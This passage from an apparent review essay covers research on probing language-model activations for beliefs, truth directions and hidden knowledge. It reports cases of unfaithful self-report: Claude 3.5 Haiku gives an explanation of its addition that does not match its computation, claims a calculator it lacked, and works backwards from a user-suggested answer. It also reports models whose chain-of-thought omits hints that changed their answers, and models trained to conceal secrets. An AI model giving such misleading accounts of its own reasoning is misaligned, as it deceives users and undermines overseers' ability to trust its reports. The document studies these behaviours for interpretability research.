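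**Misrepresentation** means that the activations must be able to represent the property incorrectly. In Harding's example, the early language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation works only if activations can mark a noun as a verb and later layers then treat it as one. Similarly, a model might mark "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. A probe that scored the statement as false would then misreport what the model represents, even though the statement is in fact false.

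Yetman (2025) sees no need to list the last condition, misrepresentation, separately. The argument in *Representation in large language models* uses the example of a traveller who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round and gets lost as reliably as others using it arrive. The map is the same in both cases, so its accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure.

### Four standards for belief

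A signal for plural nouns could meet Harding's conditions, so meeting them is not enough for a signal to count as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for belief, each of which a signal can meet to varying degrees.

**Accuracy** requires a truth probe to be mostly right about simple facts the model should have learned, such as capital cities, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, not on disputed claims such as "string theory is correct", where a way of reading beliefs would be most useful.

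**Coherence** means that the probe's scores are consistent with one another. If it scores "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, it should score the negation as false, and rewording the sentence should not change the result. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, so the probe should score exactly one of those claims as true. But a probe that tracked what most people believe could pass many of the same tests, so passing them does not show that a probe tracks truth.

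**Uniformity** requires that a signal can be read the same way across subjects. A direction that points towards "true" for statements about cities but "false" for statements about chemistry would be little help on a new topic.

**Use** is close to Harding's condition, but the signal has to guide the model in the way a belief would. Suppose it is raining, and a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple takes the umbrella. If it takes the newspaper after researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", that would be evidence of use. In general the test is harder to design, because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. A deceiver and an honest speaker can both use the same true belief and give different answers.

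### Early truth probes and the word "not"

The same two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, had already tested whether probes met such standards in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained each probe, a small neural network, on statements about several topics, such as animals and inventions, and tested it on a topic left out of its training. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer.

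Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the "not" would have scored about 18 per cent (100 minus the earlier 82), so the probes responded to the negation in some way but did not handle it correctly. New probes trained on the original version of every test statement, along with 550 negated statements about companies, reached only 53 to 60 per cent. Contrast-consistent search, a method that trains a probe without labels, reached 50 to 57 per cent.

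The probes had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. Levinstein and Herrmann list candidates such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". Adding negations to the training data rules out the first. It is much harder to rule out a property that matches truth on every statement whose label is beyond dispute.

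Even an accurate probe may not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster predicts well by reversing whatever the uncle says. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't what he believes, and he buys shares based on his own opinion.

Later work has resolved much of the failure on negated statements. Bürger and colleagues separated two directions in the activations: a polarity direction, which classifies affirmative statements correctly but reverses the labels on negated ones, and a general truth direction, which works for both. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argued that the earlier failure was due more to the model than to the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated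 versions, counting any AUC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. The probes succeeded on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

A probe's results also depend on the layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on similar sentences. But between layers 4 and 10 they got negated sentences almost exactly backwards, with an AUC near 0, and they got them right only in the middle layers. At layer 12, the polarity and general directions were about equally strong. Bao and colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B at that layer, so some of the failures they found may be due to reading too early. Reading too early can't explain Levinstein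 and Herrmann's 2023 result, because they used layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model.

Uniformity remains a problem. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts carried over poorly to statements that require counting or arithmetic. Asking the model to assess whether a statement is correct also changed the direction the probes found.

Two models in *Represented but misread* (2026) show how negation can create a false gap, where a model appears to represent the right answers but fail to give them. Both were base models, trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Probes separated true from false negated statements about cities perfectly, while the models' own answers did much worse. The OLMo 2 model's answers scored 0.80 and the Apertus model's scored −0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and negative scores mean a reversed order.

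But a probe trained on simple affirmative statements got the negated ones backwards in both models. The direction it had found tracked whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the "not". A probe trained only on negated statements could therefore get a perfect score by detecting this match and reversing it. Such a score would show that the models link Paris with France, but not that they had worked out that "Paris is not in France" is false.

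### Why a powerful probe finds what the model ignores

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to estimate how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. Their main example was labelling words by part of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels were random, a probe could succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

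Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control its **selectivity**. A linear probe, which computes only weighted sums, scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A larger probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. It was much better at memorising but barely more accurate on the real task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points, with accuracy on the real task still at 97.2 per cent.

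Large probes can do this because activations usually preserve most of the input. If they preserve all of it, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. For example, a probe that is itself a language model could reconstruct the question about Canberra from the activations and answer it using facts from its own training, even if the model under study had learned nothing about Australia.

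A researcher could build a similar control for a truth probe by giving each city a random true-or-false label. Bao and colleagues instead replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Their probes then reached AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes' success depended on the model's training.

Accuracy on a control task depends on the model's activations as well as the probe's power. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy drops substantially when the model's weights are random. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring probes instead by how compactly they encode the labels given the activations. These methods make a claim of decodability more trustworthy, but they don't test whether the model uses the information.

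### Which parts of a probe drive the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses the information a probe detects by breaking the probe into parts. They showed factual statements to Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, told it to respond incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered True or False. Their probe, the general truth direction from Bürger and colleagues, separated true from false statements at layer 20 with an AUC of 0.98.

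To divide the probe into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. This one had 16,384 features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and activity fᵢ, and the probe has direction w, then

probe score ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ).

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by alignment with the probe (the size of w · dᵢ) and separately by sensitivity, meaning how much a small change in the feature would move the margin between True and False. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, but most of the features most aligned with the probe were not the ones to which the answer was most sensitive.

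Next they removed groups of features and let the later layers run as usual. The table gives averages over five runs, each with 16 features removed. The model still answered True or False every time, so the changes do not reflect a general breakdown.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
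| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features that ranked high on both lists flipped twice as many answers as removing the most aligned features, but changed the probe's score less. This is a double dissociation between the probe's score and the model's answer, so a single quantity cannot explain both effects unless at least one of them sometimes shrinks as that quantity grows.

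Alignment with the probe's direction is a poor guide to a feature's contribution, because even a perfectly aligned feature contributes nothing when its activity is zero. Choosing features by both alignment and activity worked better. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, so the direction did affect behaviour, but researchers could not tell from the probe's weights alone which features were responsible.

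In a run on 800 statements, removing the 16 features high on both rankings changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. Accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent, which implies that at least 70 of the 86 were true statements that the model had originally labelled True, as we would expect if the features carried evidence of truth. The results are less informative about deception, because the model was barely following the instruction to answer wrongly. It had answered True to 710 of the 800 statements before the removal. Tiwari and colleagues also caution that their main analysis covers one model and one layer.

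### When a language model describes the activations

Instead of training a probe, researchers can pass one model's activations to a second model, called a verbaliser, and ask it questions about them. The answers are easy to use because they are in ordinary language, but they may reflect what the verbaliser learned in training rather than what is in the activations. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether two such methods, Patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning (LIT), convey anything that the input text doesn't.

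Li and colleagues began with questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, they gave a model the original text without the activations. With Llama models, the verbaliser LIT and the text-only model both averaged 64 per cent across six kinds of question, while Patchscopes, another verbaliser, averaged 38 per cent. With Ministral models, the text-only model did better than either verbaliser. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations. The scores for answers based on the reconstructed text mostly matched the verbalisers' scores, so a verbaliser could do well on these questions just by recovering the text.

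A fair test needs facts that only the first model has learned. Li and colleagues therefore invented people, with details such as a home country and a favourite food, and trained the first model on their biographies. When the names and details were both made up, the two methods scored zero on every question. In another version, the details were real but shuffled, so a person's name gave no clue to their country. The verbalisers then did better when scored against the original, stereotypical pairings than against what the first model had learned.

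The LIT verbaliser still scored zero after training on the same invented facts. A linear probe scored 25 per cent, against 10 per cent for chance, so some of the information was decodable, but the verbalisers didn't convey it. Their answers were unsupported statements about another model. These results cover only two methods and question-answering tasks, and a newer verbaliser might succeed. It would still need to be compared with results from the text alone and tested on facts it couldn't already have learned.

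### Belief without an inner sentence

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that tracking the truth may help a language model predict text, just as an investor who cares only about profit may still need beliefs about companies. They are responding to critics who deny that a model could have beliefs at all because it only predicts the next word. In their view, these critics confuse a goal with the means of reaching it.

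Another objection is that models may have beliefs, but researchers don't have to find them in the activations. On a dispositional account, to believe that it will rain is to be disposed to take an umbrella, cancel the picnic and say "rain" when asked. Nothing in the head has to correspond to the sentence "It will rain". Decision theorists similarly infer people's beliefs from their choices. Someone who chooses a dollar if P is true over a dollar if Q is true presumably thinks P is more likely. People also explained one another's behaviour in terms of beliefs long before anyone could examine a living brain.

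On this view, a model believes that Canberra is the capital if it sends visitors to parliament there, corrects users who say Sydney, and draws the right conclusions in other tasks. It can have this belief even if no probe ever finds a truth direction, and even a perfect probe would not establish belief in a model whose behaviour was inconsistent. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that many accounts of belief need no internal representation and that their uniformity standard goes against the spirit of such accounts.

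The reasons for looking inside a language model to find out what it believes are practical. It has no clear preferences, it can't collect on a bet, and almost all its behaviour is text. This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is for models that now work as agents, because researchers can compare an agent's actions with its statements. But a prompt can change an agent's actions as well as its answers, so researchers still have to decide which behaviour shows what it believes.

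A dispositional account still allows for a gap between belief and speech. If a model denies that Canberra is the capital but keeps booking flights there for people who want to see parliament, its actions conflict with its words, and researchers can see this without a probe. A harder case is a model that behaves consistently in every test but would act differently in an untested situation. A dispositional account implies that this model differs from one that would stay consistent, but the tests can't distinguish them. An internal measure might, although researchers would have to establish what the measured signal means from its effects in situations they can test.

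## Answers a model represents and does not give

Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, answered YES to all 1,200 questions in a logic test, although the correct answer to half of them was NO. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared these answers with two other measurements on the same questions in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* A linear probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid arguments with an AUC of 0.964. The difference between the model's output scores for YES and NO, which requires no probe, had an AUC of 0.887. So most of the information about whether an argument was valid was still present in the output scores, and was lost only when the model converted those scores into a one-word answer.

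### The logic test

Each question listed premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The 600 valid conclusions came from 30 patterns of deduction, each in 20 subject areas. Every valid conclusion had an invalid twin with one change in meaning, usually an extra or missing negation. A few twins used the same words in a different order. For example, if the premises establish that an application builds and a module has passed its tests, the twin is that the module builds and the application has passed its tests. The model also answered YES to 503 more invalid conclusions, which simple rules had generated.

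Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 of the patterns and tested it on the one they had left out, then repeated this for every pattern. That stops the probe from memorising the form of an argument, but it may still detect invalid conclusions just because they sound odd. To check, they deleted the premises, without which the argument can't be judged. The AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of the signal came from the conclusion alone. The premises mattered far more when the invalid conclusion swapped who did what to whom. For these questions the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so here the activations did encode whether the argument was valid.

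### From activation to margin to word

Each token's score is a weighted sum of the final activations, h, with a fixed list of weights, u, for that token. The margin is therefore

m = (u(YES) − u(NO)) · h,

which measures the activations along a single direction. If the model has to choose between the two words, it prints YES when m is above 0 and NO when m is below 0. Thousands of numbers become one number, and that number becomes one of two words. Neither step can add information about whether the argument is valid.

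Either step can still lose the distinction between valid and invalid arguments, though. The direction may miss the activity that distinguishes them, or it may capture that activity while every margin falls on the same side of 0. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above 0. If the margins roughly follow a bell curve, about 1 in 470,000 falls below 0, so we should expect about 0.003 NO answers in 1,200 questions. Valid arguments still tended to have higher margins than invalid ones, which is why the margin's AUC was high.

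If the threshold is the problem, moving it should make the answers more accurate. The average margins for valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 within-group standard deviations apart. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the averages is 0.86 standard deviations from each and classifies about 80.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Villuri and colleagues estimated the best threshold on 29 patterns and applied it to the remaining one, which raised accuracy from 50.0 to 81.0 per cent. Because they knew that half the answers should be YES, they could also use the median margin as the threshold, which gave the same result without labels.

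The new threshold is specific to the prompt. It gave 77 to 83 per cent accuracy on another wording of the question when the two wordings had similar offsets, but 63 to 75 per cent when the offsets differed by two standard deviations. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, larger offsets strongly predicted lower accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as moving the threshold. The average margin dropped from 4.64 standard deviations above 0 to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9 per cent. The margin's AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mostly removed the bias towards YES and did little to improve the model's logic. Letting the model write out its reasoning before answering raised accuracy to 90.2 per cent. No threshold on the original margins could have reached that accuracy, so the written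 reasoning probably added computation that the one-word answer lacked.

### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

When a model's answers carry no information, the margin and the probe together can show which of three situations it is in:

- **Miscalibration:** the margin ranks the cases well, but the threshold is in the wrong place. Changing one number repairs the answers.
- **Concealment:** a probe ranks the cases well, but the margin's AUC is close to 0.5. The verdict is in the activations, but not along the direction that the last step reads. Moving the threshold does not help, and only someone with access to the activations can recover the verdict. The term does not imply that the model intends to hide anything.
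- **Absence:** neither the probe nor the margin does much better than guessing. There is nothing to recover, or at least nothing that a linear probe can find.

On the logic test, Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated. The probe's AUC was 0.464 above chance and the margin's was 0.387 above chance, so the margin captured about 83 per cent of the probe's advantage. The rest may be concealed information, or it may appear only because the trained probe measures the same evidence with less noise. A single dissociation usually can't distinguish between these explanations.

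A second test used a maze, in which an ant starts at the centre of a grid and follows moves such as three units left and two units up. The model had to judge whether a proposed final position was correct. Each wrong position was the true endpoint of a different path, so the model could only rule it out by following the moves. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, both close to the chance level of 0.5. This result is a useful control because it shows that the method does not find a hidden verdict in every task.

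On paths of two or three steps, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The margin captured less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, so a new threshold would not help much, and concealment is the better description. In the logic test, most of the verdict reached the output scores, but that isn't true of every task, even for the same model.

### Larger models

Villuri and colleagues repeated the logic test on two larger models from the same family. The names give the number of weights in billions.

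| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice of YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin's AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe's AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 4B model's threshold was already in about the right place, so fitting a new one gained nothing. The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when it answered freely because it wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 answers, not because it reasoned worse. It got 93.7 per cent of the others right.

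The probe's lead over the margin shrank to about 0.01 in both larger models. The probe still correctly answered about 52 of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong. But its overall accuracy was only 95.0 per cent, which means that it also got about 30 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly.

### What a reader can see in the answer

In most experiments on hidden knowledge, models write free answers and a probe predicts whether each one is correct. Villuri and colleagues also tried this, asking models to write the conclusion themselves. As a baseline, they trained a classifier on ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete. For the 4B model, with two other language models judging correctness, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947 and a probe had 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be recognized from the text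 alone.

The results also depend on how researchers label the answers. Villuri and colleagues first counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the true conclusion. By that rule 15.7 per cent passed, but the judges accepted only 5.5 per cent. Keyword overlap depends partly on an answer's length and format, so a probe can predict the keyword label from those features without detecting any knowledge in the model. The activations may still contain a verdict on the answer when a model writes freely, but an experiment needs a text baseline to show this.

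All these tests used artificial tasks in English and models of at most 8 billion weights, far smaller than today's leading models. Villuri and colleagues did not change any activations, so their evidence that the model uses the verdict is that its own margin varies with validity.

### Facts that models recognise but do not produce

The best evidence for knowledge hidden more deeply comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define how well a model knows the answer to a question by comparing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one:

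K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs).

K depends on how the researchers score the answers. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, and an internal score may use its activations. By this definition, the model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

One question in the study asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, so the answer is Volvo Buses or simply Volvo, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Ranking the answers by these probabilities gets three pairs right, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, is 0.375. K rose to 0.625 when the researchers showed the model each answer and asked whether it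 was correct, and to 1 when they used a probe.

Gekhman and colleagues ran this comparison on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe had the highest K for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40 per cent higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14 per cent higher for Llama to 57 per cent higher for Gemma.

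A misplaced threshold can't explain this, because the researchers did in effect include a margin baseline. In the version that asks whether an answer is correct, the model chooses between the letters A and B, and the score is the probability of A when only these two letters count. That probability is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the margin between A and B. P always rises with m, so both put the answers in the same order. K uses only this order, and it compares answers to the same question, so even an offset that differs from question to question would cancel out. Villuri and colleagues claim that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. That fits their logic test, but not the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured after including this baseline.

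A probe can sometimes identify a correct answer that the model practically never gives. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56 per cent of the questions every answer was wrong. They then added the correct answer by hand. For 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, even though it appeared in none of the model's 1,000 samples.

There are three reasons for caution. First, the probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores got no such training. Second, the probe may have picked up on the form of the answers, because the correct answers in its training data matched the dataset's wording exactly, and the wrong ones were sampled at a setting that makes unusual text more likely. A classifier trained on the text alone would test this, but the baselines did not include one. Third, the probe reads the activations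 after the model has processed the proposed answer. A person may recognise a name on hearing it but be unable to recall it, and Gekhman and colleagues make a similar comparison with words on the tip of the tongue. If models work like this, their weights store a link between the bus and Volvo Buses, but the answer may not be in the activations when the model is asked the question. The model would then have failed to recall the answer, rather than represented it without saying it.

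Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that a probe detects errors best when it reads the model's activations at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, their probe detected Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the model's outputs. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was smaller, 0.83 to 0.79. A probe trained on one task and tested on another rarely beat the output-based scores.

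They also let the probe choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of error, including on questions that the model usually answered wrongly. This is their main evidence that a model can encode the right answer while giving the wrong one, but here they compared the probe only with the model's default answer, a random choice and a majority vote. They didn't try choosing the answer with the highest probability or the largest margin. The experiment by Gekhman and colleagues suggests that the omission matters. Choosing among 1,000 samples with a probe raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, but choosing the most probable answer raised it to 22.3, almost half of the gain.

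### An early classification of disagreements

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) were among the first to ask why probes and answers disagree. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, they sorted the disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, into three kinds. In confabulation, a term they use differently from neuropsychologists, the model is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong. They kept the quotation marks because they did not claim that the models intended anything. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model on others.

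Confident contradictions between the probes and the model's output were rare on two of the three sets of questions. On science questions, averaging GPT-J's probabilities with the probe's gave 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.6 for the probe alone and 84.1 for the model alone. So the probe and the model's output each had information that the other missed. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

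"Deception" was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where GPT-J scored 50.4 per cent and the probe 71.0. We would expect a score so close to 50 from a model that gives nearly every claim the same answer, as Qwen3-0.6B did. Liu and colleagues did not report how well the margin ranked the claims, so a bad threshold may account for some of the "deception" cases.

They measured how much a probe gains from its training by training GPT2-XL itself on correct answers. The trained model scored 6.9 percentage points higher than the probe on the science questions, 4.0 higher on CREAK, and 1.7 lower on the remaining set.

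### Three gaps from 2026

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct seems to represent whether a question can be answered, but it usually answers unanswerable questions anyway. On 3,369 questions, a linear probe separated answerable from unanswerable ones with 97.4 per cent accuracy, averaged over the two kinds. The model declined to answer only 24.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions and 27.4 per cent of the answerable ones, so its refusals barely depended on answerability. But the answerable questions came from existing quizzes, and researchers wrote the others to be hypothetical, subjective or contradictory. A probe could tell many of them apart by their style. The experiment had no text baseline and did not measure a margin between answering and declining.

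Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked eight models about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In at least 96.9 per cent of cases, a probe recovered the answer that the prompt supported. The models' own answers were right only 35 to 52.5 per cent of the time, and larger models did no better.

Several of these scores could come from a model that always gives the same answer, though Ding and Zhang argue otherwise. The right answer was YES for 38 of the 80 questions and NO for 42, so always answering YES would score 47.5 per cent and always answering NO would score 52.5. Qwen2.5-7B got exactly 42 questions wrong, as it would have by always answering YES. That doesn't prove it did so, and the lowest score, 35 per cent, needs another explanation. But without the margin's AUC, we can't tell miscalibration from concealment.

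They also intervened on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. For 30 pairs of ordinary questions, they removed the direction that distinguished the right answers, and the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two questions in a pair fell by 96 per cent. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. So the direction that distinguished the right answers does affect the output on ordinary questions, but pushing the activations along it did not reliably change the answers to the questions about imaginary worlds.

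The third gap concerns what a request requires. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, classified requests by whether they need outside information, whether they need a calculation, and whether they change something in the world. Booking a flight changes something in the world, for example, but looking one up does not. Probes on four models got all three labels right for 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of requests. When the researchers gave the models the definitions and four examples and asked for the labels in words, the models scored 54 to 69 per cent.

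Simple classifiers that saw only the text of the requests, and so had no hidden knowledge to draw on, scored 83 to 86 per cent, also far above the models' answers. Both the classifiers and the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, which probably explains most of their advantage over the models' answers. The probes did better than the classifiers on requests with misleading wording, scoring 58 to 62 per cent compared with 36 to 39 per cent.

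A probe may also find the parts of an answer in a model that hasn't put them together. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, found that probes identified which items belonged to a solution more accurately than they predicted whether the model would get the whole solution right. The study therefore does not treat high AUCs as evidence that a model has solved the task internally.

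### Finding the cause

Villuri and colleagues could identify the cause of most of Qwen3-0.6B's errors because moving the threshold fixed them. Other repairs have been less successful. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical messages, 144 of which described a danger to the patient. The model recognised 65 of the dangers, while a probe separated dangerous from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.982. Steering the activations towards those of correctly recognised dangers corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. Other methods did worse, and one that adjusted features associated with danger changed no answers.

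These failures may mean that the model does not use the information the probe found. The probe's score may also overstate how well the model represents danger. Doctors wrote 132 of the dangerous messages but only 68 of the harmless ones, and real patients wrote the rest. A classifier that could tell only whether a doctor or a patient wrote a message would reach an AUC of about 0.83.

Information can also fail to reach the place where the model forms its answer. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues tested this in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (2026) by blocking attention, the mechanism that carries information from one token to later ones. They asked models to judge sentences, for instance on grammar, and answer yes or no. When no later token could receive information from the instruction, the models' average accuracy fell by 58 percentage points, from about 66 per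 cent to about 8, but the accuracy of probes on the sentence fell by only 0.8 points. Random yes/no answers would score 50 per cent, so most of the drop must come from models no longer answering yes or no at all, which is a problem with format as well as judgment.

Format can cause subtler errors too. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one version, so it ranked the arguments almost perfectly backwards. The model's output still contained the verdict, but attached to the wrong letters, an error no threshold could fix. Oliver's Notes add that a model may spread its probability over several phrasings of the right answer, so each one looks unlikely.

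Training can also teach a model to hide what it knows. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* describes models that researchers trained to keep a secret, and tests ways to extract it, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it. To show that training caused a gap, researchers need to compare the model before and after. In Qwen3-0.6B, the later training is mostly not the cause, because the version that had only learned to predict text already answered YES to nearly everything, with margins averaging 2.6 standard deviations above 0.

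These causes can overlap. A model that has learned to conceal an answer might do it by shifting a threshold or suppressing a word, so a positive result for one cause in the table does not rule out the others.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Intervention | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The margin ranks the cases well, but nearly all margins are on one side of 0. | Fit a new threshold on some questions and apply it to others. | Accuracy rises to about the level that the margin's AUC predicts. |
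| Routing | The information is present at one layer or token but does not reach the place where the model forms its answer. | Copy the activations that carry it to that place. | The margin's AUC rises, and copying unrelated activations has no such effect. |
| Later suppression | Early layers favour the right answer and a later component lowers its score. | Ablate that component. | The margin moves back towards the right answer, and ablating other components does not move it. |
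| Format | The model links its verdict to the wrong label, or gives none of the permitted answers. | Change the labels, or compare the scores of the permitted answers directly. | Accuracy recovers while the probe's score stays the same. |
| Learned concealment | Training has taught the model to withhold or deny the content. | Ask the model from before that training, or write the start of the answer for the trained one. | The earlier model gives the answer freely, or the trained model completes it. |

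## Statements with no matching internal state

When asked to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. Asked how it got there, it replies that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model's internal computation used two paths, neither of which carried a 1. One path approximated the sum, the other worked out its last digit, and the two together gave 95.

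The sum was right, but part of the explanation was unsupported. Models make unsupported statements about the world, their reasons, their current state and their goals.

### Explanations that do not match the computation

The path for the last digit works like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The same component is active when the model predicts the year in some journal citations. When the researchers replaced it in one of these citations with the component for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses the table. The model's explanation was therefore right that 6 and 9 determine the last digit, but wrong about the carrying.

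Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add without such a guide. Nothing in that training makes the model's explanation match the way it adds. But the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, so it can't rule out a carrying step elsewhere.

The mismatch was clearer on a harder problem, which required the cosine of 23,423. The model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no trace of a calculation. In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8, which it presented as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its stated calculation to match.

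On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 0.64, the same method found the intermediate step, the square root of 64. Its failure to find a calculation of the cosine is therefore more informative, since the method can detect a real intermediate step in at least one similar problem. On the easier problem, the model also kept to the correct value whatever the user suggested.

### Written reasoning that leaves out the hint

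Tracing takes a few hours of human work even for a short prompt. A quicker test is to add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models followed cues such as a supposed expert's suggestion without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

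*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted option, and another language model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active weights explained only about 7 per cent of the variation between models. Acknowledgement was most common when the hint was a supposedly leaked answer key (79.4 per cent) and least common when it was a claim that the model had chosen the hinted option in an earlier conversation (35.5 per cent).

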